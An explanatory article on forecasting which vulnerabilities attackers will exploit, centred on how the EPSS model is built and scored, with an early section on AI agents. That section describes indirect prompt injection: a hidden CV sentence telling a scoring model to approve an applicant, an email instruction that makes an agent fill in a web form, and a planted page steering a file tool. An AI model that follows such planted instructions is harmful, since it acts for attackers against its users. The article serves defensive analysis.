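# Forecasting which AI agent vulnerabilities will be exploited

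## Software vulnerabilities, AI agents and what is being forecast

Exploit prediction means estimating which known software flaws attackers will use. It exists because researchers publish far more flaws than anyone ever attacks. A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone make a system do what its owner did not permit. For ordinary software, statistical models now estimate the probability of attack for each published vulnerability and update it daily. The best known is the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS). AI agents are language models that act through tools such as a browser, a shell or an email account. They have ordinary software vulnerabilities and also a second kind, because text that an agent reads can redirect what it does. Whether one kind of forecast can cover both depends a lot on what "exploited" means in each case.

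### From discovery to attack

Hacktron AI, an autonomous research agent, found a flaw in BeyondTrust software, which then went through the usual disclosure process. A flaw like this becomes public when it gets an entry in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a list that gives each disclosed vulnerability an identifier. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) sponsors the list, and CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* explains the procedure. A "numbering authority", which can be a software vendor, an open-source project or a research group, first reserves an identifier. The entry is published once it has a prose description and at least one public reference. The BeyondTrust flaw was published as CVE-2026-1731, which made its description available to both defenders and attackers.

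Most entries also get a severity score under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10 in steps of 0.1. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues, 2025) describes the required part of the formula, which covers how an attacker reaches the system, how complex the attack is, whether a user has to do something first, and how badly a successful attack would hurt the system's confidentiality, integrity and availability. A score of 7.0 or more is "high" and 9.0 or more is "critical". None of these inputs records whether anyone is attacking, so a flaw that scores 9.8 may never be exploited.

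Meanwhile, the vendor writes a patch, and every owner of the software has to install it. The patch also helps attackers, who can compare the old version with the new one to see what changed. Google's threat researchers think AI tools may be making this comparison easier, according to Greig's (2026) article *Google* for the news site The Record. In the BeyondTrust case, the researchers saw one group of attackers exploit the flaw within four days of disclosure and five more within seven. The attackers copied data out and installed cryptocurrency miners and other software.

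In February 2026 CISA added the flaw to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue. A listing requires a CVE identifier, reliable evidence of exploitation, and a clear remedy, usually a patch. The security company VulnCheck keeps a larger catalogue. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) found that 23% of the entries added to that catalogue in the first half of the year showed evidence of exploitation on or before the day the CVE was published. The median entry came 80 days after publication.

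### Why defenders must choose

VulnCheck had counted 100,222 CVEs for 2026 by 13 November (Cornelißen, 2026, *100.000 CVEs*), compared with 48,150 for all of 2025 in another tracker, CVE.ICU. Much of the growth comes from people using AI to search code for vulnerabilities. Attacks have also grown, but more slowly. Cisco's threat intelligence unit, Talos, reports that published CVEs rose 105% in a year, while additions to CISA's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities rose 37% (Hinton, 2026, *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*). Microsoft's October release had 1,415 advisories. Microsoft rated 85 of them critical, and attackers had exploited one.

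No large organisation can install every patch at once. Even among flaws in the KEV catalogue, organisations fully fixed only 26% in 2025, and the median full fix took 43 days, according to Verizon figures in CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*. In June 2026 CISA (2026) therefore told US federal agencies to rank their patches by whether the affected machine is open to the internet, whether the flaw is in the KEV catalogue, whether an attacker can automate the exploit, and how much control a successful attack gives. Agencies get three days to fix a flaw that meets all four criteria. CyberScoop reported that when CISA tried the rules on one large agency's backlog, 1% of the vulnerabilities fell under the three-day deadline and 60% could wait for the next system upgrade. Tod Beardsley, who used to run the KEV section at CISA, expects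 three-day deadlines to come up often and doubts that more than a hundred agencies can meet them.

The shared information that such rankings use is also becoming less complete. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) used to analyse every CVE and add its own severity score. In April, NIST (2026) announced that it would analyse only CVEs that meet certain priority criteria, and would no longer routinely add its own score when the numbering authority had already supplied one. It had fallen behind despite processing nearly 42,000 entries in 2025, more than in any earlier year.

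So a defender needs to know which one or two vulnerabilities in a hundred are likely to be exploited, preferably before an attack. The KEV catalogue can help only after somebody has seen an attack.

### What an AI agent is

An agent works in a loop, which *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) breaks into steps. The developer's standing instructions and the user's request go into the model's context, which is the text it works on. The model then generates a tool call, such as a request to open a web page. Ordinary software carries out the call and adds the result to the context, and the loop starts again. After a few rounds, the context holds text from the developer, the user and whoever wrote the web page. Separators mark where each part begins, but they are only more text in the same sequence.

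Older software had a related problem, SQL injection, and largely solved it. An attacker types part of a database command into a web form, and the database runs it. Developers prevent this by sending the command and the user's input to the database separately, so that it never runs the input as a command. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that this fix can't be applied to language models. A model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the tokens so far, and nothing in that process separates instructions from data. Developers can make attacks harder by training a model to give priority to its instructions or by marking outside text as data, but neither method creates the kind of boundary a database has, and David C thinks there may never be one.

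Test results so far fit that view. Wang and colleagues tried eight defences and found none that was at once trustworthy, useful and fast. Those that strictly limited an agent's actions often raised the running cost, up to threefold, or made the agent refuse complex tasks. A defence that blocks most attacks can still be worth having, but it leaves some chance of failure and so doesn't give the agent's owner the near-guarantee that a patch gives the owner of a database.

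Indirect prompt injection is the name for instructions planted in content that an agent reads, meant to make it act for the attacker. David C gives a harmless example. A recruiter has a model score job applications, and one candidate hides a sentence in a CV telling the model to approve it for interview. The candidate has no access to the recruiter's system and needs none. (In a direct injection the attacker types the instruction to the model himself.)

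Tool misuse occurs when an agent uses a permitted tool to do something its user or owner did not want. Suppose someone asks an assistant to summarise the morning's email. One message contains an instruction for any assistant reading it to sign the recipient up for a newsletter, and the agent opens the browser and fills in the form. The user had allowed it to fill in forms, so no access control failed. Tool misuse can also happen without an attacker. An agent told to clear an afternoon might delete appointments that the user wanted moved. Only the newsletter case would count towards a forecast of attacks.

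The damage an injection can do depends on the tools the model can use. According to David C, the worst case is whatever an attacker could do with direct access to those tools, which is not much for the recruiter's scoring model but a great deal for an agent with a shell.

### Two kinds of flaw

Software that runs or connects agents has bugs like any other software. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes one that the firm Manifold Security found in Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant. The assistant waits for the user to click before it starts one of nine built-in tasks, but its code never checked that the click was real, so another browser extension could forge one and have the assistant read the user's email. Constantin presents this as one of four attacks that share a flaw, but for forecasting it belongs in a separate category because it is a conventional bug. A programmer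 can add the missing check, and installing the corrected version removes that vulnerability.

The hidden sentence in the CV exploits an instruction-following flaw, which lies in how the model treats what it reads, so there is no faulty line of code to correct. A developer can retrain the model or add a filter, but the sentence may still work sometimes, or a reworded version may get through. An owner can have some confidence in changes to the system around the model. David C likes a rule from an exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: while a model handles text from some party, it should have only that party's privileges. An agent reading a stranger's email could then use only the tools its owner would let a stranger use.

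This difference determines what a forecaster can measure. A conventional flaw has affected versions and a fixed version, so a forecaster can count the exposed machines, and that number falls as owners install the patch. For an instruction-following flaw, a forecaster can measure how often attacks succeed, but that rate varies with the model, the wording of the attack and the task, and the flaw has no definite end date.

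Real attacks can also combine a software flaw with malicious instructions to the model. For example, a hypothetical agent might read web pages and save notes through a file tool. The tool is supposed to write only inside one folder, but it doesn't check file names, so a crafted name can make it write elsewhere. Outsiders can't call the tool directly, but an attacker can publish a page that tells the agent to save a note under such a name. If the agent complies, the tool overwrites a file outside the folder. Patching the tool would prevent this, but the agent would be just as likely to follow instructions on the next page. A CVE entry would most naturally describe the missing check, but the chance that anyone exploits it depends on how often the model follows such instructions, which a forecast based only on the code would miss.

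### Five things that "exploited" can mean

Reports of attacks on agents use the word "exploited" for quite different events. The CV example is enough to tell them apart.

| Event | In the CV example | Who could know of it |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | A researcher shows on a test system that hidden text changes the score | Anyone who reads the write-up |
| Planted attempt | A real applicant hides such text in a CV | Anyone who searches the documents |
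| Attempt that reaches an agent | The recruiter's system reads that CV | The recruiter, if the system logs what it reads |
| Agent that complies | The system approves the applicant because of the hidden text | The recruiter, after checking what the score would have been without it |
| Actual harm | A better candidate loses the interview | Possibly nobody |

For conventional flaws, exploitation begins at the third event. CISA's definition excludes scanning, security research and proof-of-concept code, but it includes failed attempts, even those against a honeypot (a decoy machine set up to attract attackers). An attacker must have run code against a real target, intending to succeed, but the target need not comply or suffer harm.

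Few vulnerabilities go from the first event to the third. VulnCheck (2026) found exploit code for more than 10,000 vulnerabilities with 2025 CVE identifiers, roughly a fifth of that year's total, though much of the AI-generated code did not work. Attackers had exploited about 1% of the year's CVEs by the end of December. Predicting an attack on every vulnerability with published exploit code would have been wrong about nineteen times out of twenty, at least within that period.

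An attack on an AI agent can fail at more stages than an attack on a server. An attacker sends an attack directly to a server, but an instruction planted in a document or web page has no effect until an agent reads it, which may never happen. Even then, the agent may not comply. The number of planted instructions is therefore a poor measure of how often agents comply, and a worse measure of harm.

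### The forecasting question

A forecast can be scored only if it specifies an event, a population and a time window. In EPSS, the event is observed exploitation activity, meaning a recorded attempt, whether or not it succeeded. The population is all published CVEs, and the window is the next 30 days.

Changing any one of the three changes the answer. Garrity counted 495 newly exploited vulnerabilities in the first half of 2026 and put their ratio to newly published ones at 1.4%, which implies about 35,000 newly published vulnerabilities. Many of the 495 were older flaws that attackers had only just begun to exploit. Counting only new CVEs exploited within 31 days of publication gives about 200, or about 0.6%. The choice of event matters as much. Greig reports that Google's researchers counted 141 vulnerabilities that were both disclosed and exploited between January and August, far fewer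 than Garrity's 495 despite the longer period.

A forecasting question about an agent flaw might be how likely it is that, in the next 30 days, someone other than a researcher will plant an instruction that reaches a deployed agent and makes it use a tool against its user's wishes. This specifies the event (the fourth row of the table) and the window, but not the population, which can greatly change the answer. Suppose a product has 50,000 deployments and each has one chance in 10,000 of such an event in a month. If the deployments are independent, the chance that it happens to at least one of them is 1 − (1 − 0.0001)^50,000, or about 99%. (They won't be quite independent, since one planted page can reach many agents.) The event is therefore almost certain for the product as a whole, even though it is very unlikely for any one customer.

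## How an exploit prediction model is built

EPSS estimates its probabilities from records of past attacks. Its builders collect these records and data about each published CVE, then fit a model that links the two. They measure how well the model predicts and rerun it every day on fresh data. The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), which hosts the project and publishes the scores, explains this process in *The EPSS Model*. EPSS has gone through five versions since 2019. *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2023) documents version 3, from the attack data to the tests.

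### The attack records

Fortinet, AlienVault, the Shadowserver Foundation and GreyNoise supplied the labels for version 3. They run honeypots and intrusion detection systems, and Fortinet alone manages tens of thousands of these devices. Intrusion detection systems compare network traffic, or activity on a machine, with a library of signatures. A signature is a pattern typical of one attack, such as a malformed request to a particular page of a particular product. When traffic matches the signature for a CVE, the organisation reports that CVE and the date.

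Jacobs and colleagues merged these reports into a single yes or no for each CVE on each day. A day counts as a yes whether it has one report from one source or ten thousand from all four. From July 2016 to December 2022 they collected 6.4 million yeses across 12,243 CVEs, which is 6.4% of the 192,035 published by the end of that period. Each attacked CVE had an average of about 520 days of recorded attacks, so attackers kept using at least some of these flaws for well over a year.

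When a vulnerability was exploited matters as much as whether it was. According to FIRST, exploitation comes in bursts and is often sporadic or local. A report that attackers have used a vulnerability doesn't show whether they did so before or after someone published exploit code, or whether they are still doing it. EPSS therefore treats a listing in CISA's KEV catalogue as a feature and not as a label, because the listing's date shows when CISA added the entry, not when attackers exploited the vulnerability. The model has to learn from the attack records what happens after a listing. Attackers might lose interest because defenders patch listed flaws first, or the listing might draw their attention.

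Daily records also let the builders choose the forecast window. The EPSS group chose 30 days because many organisations patch monthly.

### What the sensors miss

A yes means only that somebody tried to exploit the vulnerability, even if the target machine didn't have it. Attempts by researchers also count. CISA's definition excludes them, but the EPSS sensors can't reliably distinguish a researcher's probe from a criminal's. Jacobs and colleagues think researchers account for only a small part of the activity, based on their own experience and conversations with the data providers, but they had no way to estimate the share. F5 Labs, a security research group that has since become a data partner, contributes records of both internet-wide scanning and attempted exploitation.

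The sensors also produce nothing when nobody has written a signature, which happens with brand-new attacks and, for some kinds of flaw, all the time. *Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2019), the paper behind version 1, gives the example of cross-site scripting, where an attacker gets a website to run his code in other visitors' browsers. These attacks look much alike across sites, so security companies write signatures for the whole class and rarely for one CVE. An alert then can't be matched to a CVE, and the flaw looks as if nobody attacks it. Version 1 left out the variables for several such classes so that its predictions wouldn't reflect how signatures are written instead of which flaws are attacked. Version 3 does include a variable for cross-site scripting, the most common type of weakness in its data with 20,797 CVEs, so its predictions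 may have this bias.

The sensors are mostly at the edge of an organisation's network, facing the internet, so they are poor at recording attacks that start on a machine the attacker already controls or that need physical access. They also mostly can't detect attacks on industrial control systems, medical devices and vehicles. Jacobs and colleagues mention CVE-2022-37418, a flaw in the remote keyless entry of certain cars, which a thief could exploit repeatedly without setting off a network sensor.

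These gaps can bias both the model and its evaluation. If the sensors consistently miss one kind of attack, the model learns to give low probabilities to the flaws that attack exploits, and a test that uses the same sensors will count those low probabilities as correct. Jacobs and colleagues claim only that the data plausibly represent mass exploitation, and that their findings should generalise to network attacks on public-facing systems. That claim seems fair, but it is not much help with an instruction hidden in an email that an agent reads, because no signature for a CVE is likely to match it.

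### The features, and the cut to 1,477

For each CVE, version 3 records whether exploit code appears in three public collections, whether the flaw is on lists such as KEV, and how often people mentioned the flaw on Twitter in the past 7, 30 and 90 days. It also records whether four security testing tools can scan for the flaw and how many references the CVE entry has. The remaining inputs describe the flaw itself: 147 keywords from the written description, the components of the CVSS score, the type of weakness, the vendor, and the number of days since publication.

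There were 28,724 candidate variables, most of them yes-or-no entries for a particular vendor or type of weakness. Training on all of them was not technically feasible, so the builders dropped those that occurred too rarely, a method they call "naive, yet demonstrably effective". They kept 1,477, of which 1,096 are vendor names. A vendor needed at least ten CVEs to get its own variable, because adding rarer vendors brought no improvement.

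The cut makes sense for the data as a whole, but it has a drawback for new kinds of software. If a young company that makes a tool for running agents has only four CVEs, the model has no feature for that company and must score its flaws using the remaining features.

The US vulnerability database had scored 73,327 older vulnerabilities only under version 2 of CVSS, so the builders trained a small neural network to estimate their version 3 components. In validation, the network got the complete set of components right 74.9% of the time and most individual components right almost always.

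### From a spreadsheet formula to boosted trees

Version 1 used logistic regression and was simple enough to calculate by hand. Every flaw starts at −6.18 points, and each of its properties adds or subtracts a fixed number. A formula then turns the total *s* into a probability, 1 / (1 + e^−s). For example, a vulnerability in a Microsoft product (+2.44) might let a remote attacker (+0.23) run code (+0.57) and have three references in its CVE entry (+1.40, taking the formula's logarithm as natural). Its total would be −1.54, which gives an 18% chance of attack in the first year. Published exploit code would add 1.50 points and raise the probability to 49%.

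Exploit code adds the same 1.50 points whether the flaw is in Windows or in an obscure blog plug-in, though it may matter a great deal for one and hardly at all for the other. A logistic regression can represent this difference only if someone anticipates the combination and adds a variable for it. With more than a thousand features, there are too many combinations for anyone to go through.

Decision trees find such combinations from the data. A tree sorts CVEs by a series of conditions. The first might separate flaws with public exploit code from those without, and the next might split those with exploit code by whether an attacker can reach them over a network. The final groups are called leaves, and each leaf holds a number that raises or lowers the prediction for every CVE in it.

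One tree makes a crude model, so version 3 uses gradient boosting, which builds many trees one after another. Suppose the model so far gives a CVE a 4% chance, but attackers did target it, so the prediction was far too low. The training program builds the next tree to fit such errors, looking for conditions that separate CVEs whose predictions were too low from those whose predictions were too high. It adds a fraction of the new tree's correction to the running total, calculates the remaining errors, and builds another tree. A CVE's final score is the sum of its leaf values from all the trees, converted to a probability.

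Version 3 does this with XGBoost, a widely used program. It builds 65 trees, each up to 20 conditions deep, and adds 11% of each tree's correction. Adding only part of each correction and building each tree on a random three quarters of the cases make the model less likely to fit chance patterns in the training data.

Jacobs and colleagues also trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, on the same features. It scored 0.7374 on a measure explained below, slightly worse than the boosted trees' 0.7795. They attribute the difference to boosted trees being well suited to data in tables and less likely to overfit.

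### Testing on a month the model has not seen

A forecasting model should be tested on events later than anything it learned from. If the builders had split their records at random, the model could have trained on attacks from December and then been tested on November's, so they split by time. To choose the settings, they trained the model on data up to 31 October 2021, made predictions from the state of every CVE on 1 December, and checked them against attacks up to 30 December.

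They guarded against a second kind of leak. The same CVE appears in the data many times, with a new row whenever one of its features changes, so a model could do well by recognising a CVE it had seen in training. During tuning, they therefore divided the CVEs into five groups and tested a model on each group after training it on the other four.

The model's developers also tried training periods of six months, one year, two years and three years. One year performed slightly better than the others. They trained the final version 3 model on data from November 2021 to October 2022, and the main test used data from December 2022.

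Once a model is in service, its trees stay the same and only the inputs change. If someone releases exploit code for a CVE, the CVE's score can rise at the next daily update. Empirical Security, which now generates the scores for FIRST, provides hourly updates to paying customers, according to its *EPSS Models* documentation.

Each score covers only the next 30 days. If months were independent, a CVE that scored 5% every month would have about a 46% chance of attack over a year (1 − 0.95^12). But attacks come in bursts, so the true figure could be quite different. A first-year probability from version 1 isn't directly comparable with a 30-day probability from a later version.

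### Coverage, efficiency and effort

To use the scores, a defender picks a threshold and patches every CVE that scores at or above it. Three numbers describe the result. Coverage, which machine-learning researchers call recall, is the share of attacked CVEs that the strategy selects. Efficiency, which they call precision, is the share of selected CVEs that attackers later attacked. Effort is the share of all CVEs that the strategy selects.

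At a threshold of 0.36, version 3 had 67.8% coverage, 78.5% efficiency and 3.5% effort in December 2022. For the 192,035 CVEs in the data, those percentages give roughly the following counts.

| | Attacked in December 2022 | Not attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Score of 0.36 or more | 5,280 | 1,440 |
| Score below 0.36 | 2,500 | 182,800 |

Effort is the top row's share of all CVEs, 6,720 out of 192,035. Efficiency is 5,280 out of 6,720. Coverage is 5,280 out of the 7,780 in the left-hand column, which fits the "almost 8,000" attacked CVEs that Jacobs and colleagues report for that month. The base rate was 7,780 out of 192,035, or about 4%.

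The 0.36 threshold is the one with the highest F1 score, which is twice the product of coverage and efficiency divided by their sum (0.728 here). F1 gives the two equal weight, but a defender may not. A hospital that can't risk a break-in might accept many unnecessary patches to avoid missing one that matters. Lowering the threshold to 0.088 raises coverage to 82% and effort to 7.3%. That means patching about 7,300 more CVEs, of which about 1,100, or roughly one in seven, are attacked within the month. Whether that is a good trade depends on how burdensome a patch is and how much harm a missed attack would do, which is why FIRST has never recommended a threshold.

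Effort is also measured as a share of all published CVEs, but no organisation runs all of the affected software. A firm has to count how many of its own open vulnerabilities score above a threshold to know its workload. For comparison, FIRST cites research showing that most organisations manage to fix 10% to 15% of their open vulnerabilities in a month.

To compare models without choosing a threshold, the builders plot efficiency against coverage at every possible threshold. The area under that curve, called the precision-recall AUC, amounts to the average efficiency across all levels of coverage. A perfect ranking scores 1. A random ranking's efficiency equals the base rate at every threshold, so it would have scored about 0.04 in December 2022. Accuracy would be useless here because a model that predicted no attacks at all would have been right 96% of the time.

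Version 3 scored 0.7795 on this measure. Ranking CVEs by their CVSS base score gave 0.051, hardly better than picking them at random.

### EPSS against CVSS

Many organisations patch everything with a CVSS score of 7 or more. The cleanest way to compare this strategy with EPSS is to hold coverage fixed and measure how much work each takes to reach it. Jacobs and colleagues did this for EPSS version 3, and Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4* repeated it for version 4 with newer data.

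| Strategy | Coverage | Effort | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS 7 and above, December 2022 | 82.1% | 58.1% | about 6% |
| EPSS version 3, same month | 82% | 7.3% | about 45% |
| CVSS 7 and above, version 4 test | 74.6% | 50.7% | about 6% |
| EPSS version 4, same data | about the same | 6% | 47% |

(The efficiencies for December 2022 can be calculated from the other figures and the base rate.) In the first comparison, a defender using CVSS would patch about 110,000 vulnerabilities to cover the same number of attacked ones as a defender using EPSS, who would patch just under 14,000. In both comparisons, EPSS reduces the number of vulnerabilities to patch by a factor of eight.

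Version 3 of EPSS also outperforms CVSS when effort is held constant. A defender who can patch about 15% of all CVEs covers 33.5% of the attacked ones by starting with the highest CVSS scores, and 90.4% by starting with the highest EPSS scores.

CVSS predicts exploitation poorly because it rates only severity. Over half of all scored vulnerabilities get 7 or more, so a list of them would contain most of the attacked CVEs even if the score were unrelated to exploitation. In the December 2022 test, a random 58% of CVEs would have contained about 58% of the attacked ones. Selecting by CVSS score raised that by 24 percentage points, to about 82%.

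But EPSS has an advantage over CVSS that the percentages don't show. Its builders trained it on reports from the same sensors they used to score both systems, whereas CVSS was not fitted to those reports. The KEV catalogue shows how much this could matter. Patching only the flaws on the KEV list on 1 December 2022 would have had an efficiency of 53.2%, so the sensors recorded no attempt that month on nearly half of the flaws that CISA had confirmed as exploited. Some of those attacks had surely stopped, but others may have been too few or too targeted for a sensor to catch, and those may be the ones a ministry or defence contractor has to worry about.

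By the same measure, the KEV list covered only 5.9% of attacked CVEs. Patching every CVE that has a module in Metasploit, a popular toolkit for testing and breaking into systems, did better. It covered 14.9% with an efficiency of 60.5%, and required about twice as many patches as the KEV list. This rule is useful for someone who can fix very little, but it misses 85% of attacked CVEs.

In all these tests, an attacked CVE counts once, whether the sensors recorded one attempt or a million, and whether a successful attack would crash a web page or expose a hospital's records. Covering 82% of attacked vulnerabilities therefore doesn't necessarily prevent 82% of the damage. Defenders still need to estimate the consequences of an attack, and the components of CVSS are one way to do that.

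### Five versions

| Version | Scores published | Prediction | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | January 2021 | Attack in the first year after publication | Logistic regression, 16 variables |
| 2 | March 2022 | Attack in the next 30 days | Boosted trees, 1,164 variables |
| 3 | March 2023 | Attack in the next 30 days | Boosted trees, 1,477 variables |
| 4 | March 2025 | Attack in the next 30 days | Machine learning, with malware and endpoint data |
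| 5 | June 2026 | Attack in the next 30 days | New optimisation and calibration |

Jacobs and colleagues built version 1 from 25,159 vulnerabilities published between June 2016 and June 2018. Attackers exploited 921 of them, or 3.7%, within a year of publication. The builders wanted anyone to be able to run the model in a spreadsheet using public information, so they stopped at 16 variables, beyond which adding more helped little. This design also let a company score a flaw that had no CVE or that it had not yet made public, which later versions did not allow.

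The one-year window was the main weakness. A security team deciding what to patch this month gains little from a probability that covers the whole first year after publication, and the window excluded older flaws. It also delayed training, because the builders had to wait a full year to learn the outcome for any new CVE. *EPSS Version 2 Is Out*, published by Cyentia, the research firm where Jacobs then worked, notes that attackers were still exploiting vulnerabilities from 2012 ten years later. Version 2 therefore switched to predicting exploitation in the next 30 days, for every published CVE of any age. It also moved the calculation from users' spreadsheets to a central system, which allowed over a thousand variables and daily updates. As a result, however, EPSS could no longer score anything without a CVE identifier.

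Version 3 brought more sources of attack data and more careful tuning. On the December 2022 test, version 1 scored a precision-recall AUC of 0.2998, version 2 scored 0.4288 and version 3 scored 0.7795. These three numbers are comparable because all the models faced the same CVEs and the same attacks. (Version 1 did have the handicap of a test on 30 days when its builders had designed it to predict a year.)

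Version 3's builders say it became slightly less accurate over the next two years. Jacobs (2025) announced version 4 on 17 March 2025. The biggest change was in the labels, which now included malware activity and detections on individual machines as well as network sensors. This partly fills the gap in coverage behind the network's edge. Empirical Security counted about 12,000 exploited CVEs a month under the wider definition. Version 4 also uses mentions from hundreds of websites and reports from a bug bounty platform. When the US vulnerability database has not analysed an entry, the model can use information from the CVE programme instead, which has become more useful since NIST cut back its analysis.

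The meaning of a score changed when the labels did. Empirical Security's *EPSS* compares how much work each threshold required under versions 3 and 4, using February 2025 data. The two curves cross at a probability of about 2.5%. An organisation with a rule such as "patch everything above 10%" could therefore find a different number of vulnerabilities above that threshold on the day of the switch, even though attackers had done nothing new. The company thinks the malware data probably caused the shift. Any forecast of attacks on agents would have the same problem whenever its owners added a new source of incident reports.

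Version 5 followed on 15 June 2026 and scores more than 318,000 CVEs. According to Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here*, the new version has better optimisation, recalibrated probabilities and an improved classifier for recognising exploit code online. On data from 4 May 2026 it scored 0.633, against 0.514 for version 4, a gain of 23%. The announcement doesn't list the features, training period or label sources. FIRST's explanation of the model doesn't give these details either, and the copy that ThreatCluster, a security news aggregator, stored in September 2026 still uses an example from October 2023. Version 3 is therefore still the one to study for how EPSS works internally.

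The drop from version 3's 0.7795 to 0.633 doesn't by itself show that EPSS has got worse, because the two tests differ in ways that change the score regardless of the model's quality. One difference is the base rate, the share of CVEs counted as attacked. Empirical Security says a random guess would have scored about 0.025 in May 2026, which implies a base rate of about 2.5%, compared with 4% in December 2022. Suppose version 3 kept its threshold of 0.36, still caught 67.8% of attacked CVEs and still wrongly selected 0.8% of the others. At a base rate of 2.5%, its efficiency would drop from 78.5% to about 69%, because it would catch fewer attacked CVEs while raising about as many false alarms.

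The labels differ too. Version 3 was not tested on predicting the malware and endpoint reports that version 4 added, and the list of CVEs has grown by about 126,000 since version 3's test. Even the two most recent announcements give different counts of attacked CVEs. One implies about 8,000 (2.5% of 318,000), a third fewer than the 12,000 a month that Empirical Security reported for version 4. Either attackers targeted fewer vulnerabilities or the company counted them differently.

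The comparison between versions 4 and 5 is fair in that both were tested on the same data. But it covers only one date, when version 4 was more than a year old, and version 3 had lost some accuracy at a similar age. Part of version 5's lead may come from training on more recent attacks, and the announcement doesn't provide enough information to tell how much.

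## Which features drive the predictions

Jacobs and colleagues sort the 1,477 features of EPSS version 3 into ten families. (Numbers in brackets are CVEs.)

| Family | Features | What they record |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit code | 3 | An entry in the archive Exploit-DB (20,604), on GitHub (4,049) or in Metasploit (1,905) |
| Public lists | 3 | KEV (866), Google Project Zero's list of flaws attacked before a patch existed (162), advisories from the bug bounty programme Zero Day Initiative (7,356) |
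| Social media | 3 | Tweets naming the CVE in the past 7, 30 and 90 days |
| Scanning tools | 4 | Whether Nuclei (1,548), Jaeles (206), Intrigue (169) or Sn1per (63) can scan for the flaw |
| References | 17 | The number of references in the CVE entry, and the number with each of 16 labels, such as "patch" or "exploit" |
| Description keywords | 147 | Phrases such as "remote attacker" (80,942) and "code execution" (31,330) |
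| CVSS metrics | 15 | The components of the severity score |
| Weakness type | 188 | 186 common types, one feature for rarer types and one for missing data |
| Vendor | 1,096 | One feature for each vendor with at least ten CVEs |
| Age | 1 | Days since publication |

Three quarters of the features are vendor names and only three concern exploit code, so the number of features in a family doesn't indicate its influence. (The paper's text gives 1,040 vendor features, but its table gives 1,096, and only the table's figure fits the total of 1,477.) The model's builders included vendors because they suspected that attackers prefer products with many users. The model has no direct count of installations, so it uses the vendor's name as a proxy.

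Besides the new data sources already described, Empirical Security lists some smaller changes in version 4. The builders grouped the weakness types into 22 broad categories, added the vulnerabilities that Shodan (a search engine for internet-connected machines) scans for, and dropped a handful of sources that had stopped updating. For version 5, it mentions small improvements to features and data feeds, along with the better exploit-code classifier. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, a 2026 study of software firms that got stronger AI tools for finding bugs, offers a rough check on how much version 5 changed the scores. It compares scores for the same vulnerabilities just before and after the switch in June. The mean hardly moved, though individual scores could still have moved a lot in both directions.

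### How SHAP divides up a score

Anyone could read the influence of a feature in version 1 straight from its formula, because each property added a fixed number of points. Version 3 has 65 trees, and the same feature can appear in many of them, under different conditions each time. Jacobs and colleagues therefore used SHAP values, a general method for dividing a model's output among its inputs. For each CVE, it splits the score into a baseline and one contribution per feature:

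score = φ₀ + φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ₁₄₇₇

Here φ₀ is the baseline, the model's average output, and each other term is the amount one feature adds or subtracts for this CVE. The terms sum to the model's output, which is the total of the trees' leaf values before conversion to a probability.

A feature's effect is hard to isolate because it depends on what else is true of the flaw. In an invented example, a model's average output over all CVEs is −5. The average is −4 among CVEs with public exploit code, −4.5 among those that a remote attacker can exploit, and −2 among those with both properties. Exploit code adds 1 if it is counted first (from −5 to −4) and 2.5 if it is counted after remote access (from −4.5 to −2). SHAP averages the two orders, so exploit code contributes 1.75. Remote access adds 0.5 if it is counted first and 2 if it is counted second, so it contributes 1.25. The two contributions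 add up to 3, the difference between −5 and −2. With more features, SHAP averages over every possible order.

Now suppose the invented CVE also has many references, which add 0.9 in any order, and comes from an obscure vendor, which subtracts 0.4.

| Part of the invented score | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Baseline | −5.00 |
| Public exploit code | +1.75 |
| Remote access | +1.25 |
| Many references | +0.90 |
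| Obscure vendor | −0.40 |
| Total | −1.50 |

The formula 1 / (1 + e^−s) turns the total of −1.50 into a probability of 18%, compared with 0.7% for the baseline alone. The number of percentage points the references add depends on the rest of the total. Here they add ten, because without their 0.9 the total would be −2.4, or 8%. Added directly to the baseline, the same 0.9 would raise the probability only from 0.7% to 1.6%.

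### The published ranking

Jacobs and colleagues ranked the features by the average size of their contributions across CVEs, ignoring sign, so the ranking shows how much a feature changes scores but not in which direction. The number of references ranked first, followed by "remote attackers", "code execution" and an entry in Exploit-DB. Among feature families, exploit code ranked first. Most of the 1,477 features hardly change the scores, though every family has a few cases where a feature makes a large difference.

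Exploit code leads the ranking of feature families, while the number of references leads the ranking of single features. The difference arises because a family's figure appears to be an average over all its features, which favours small families in which every feature matters. In an invented example, the three exploit-code features have average contributions of 0.30, 0.15 and 0.15, the reference count has 0.40, and each of the 16 reference labels has 0.02. Exploit code then averages 0.20 per feature and references about 0.04, even though the reference count is the strongest single feature. Adding up the contributions instead would put references ahead, with 0.72 against 0.60. Averaging probably lowers the vendor family's figure the most, since nearly all of its 1,096 features are irrelevant to any given CVE.

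The ranking may also understate GitHub's importance. Exploit-DB had by far the most entries in total, but in 2022 it added only 196, while people published 1,591 exploits on GitHub. An average across all CVEs gives a lot of weight to old flaws, whose exploit code is mostly in Exploit-DB. For a new flaw, a GitHub repository may well be the more useful signal.

Nobody outside the project can check this ranking because, as Koscinski and colleagues note, FIRST doesn't share the data, the model or the source code. According to FIRST's *Frequently Asked Questions*, several commercial partners asked it not to share their data. The announcements of versions 4 and 5 contain no new ranking, so the order above describes a model that FIRST replaced in March 2025.

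### Causes, proxies and consequences

A feature only has to correlate with attacks to be useful in EPSS, and features can do so for quite different reasons. SHAP doesn't distinguish between these reasons because it explains how the model calculated a score, not why an attacker chose a target.

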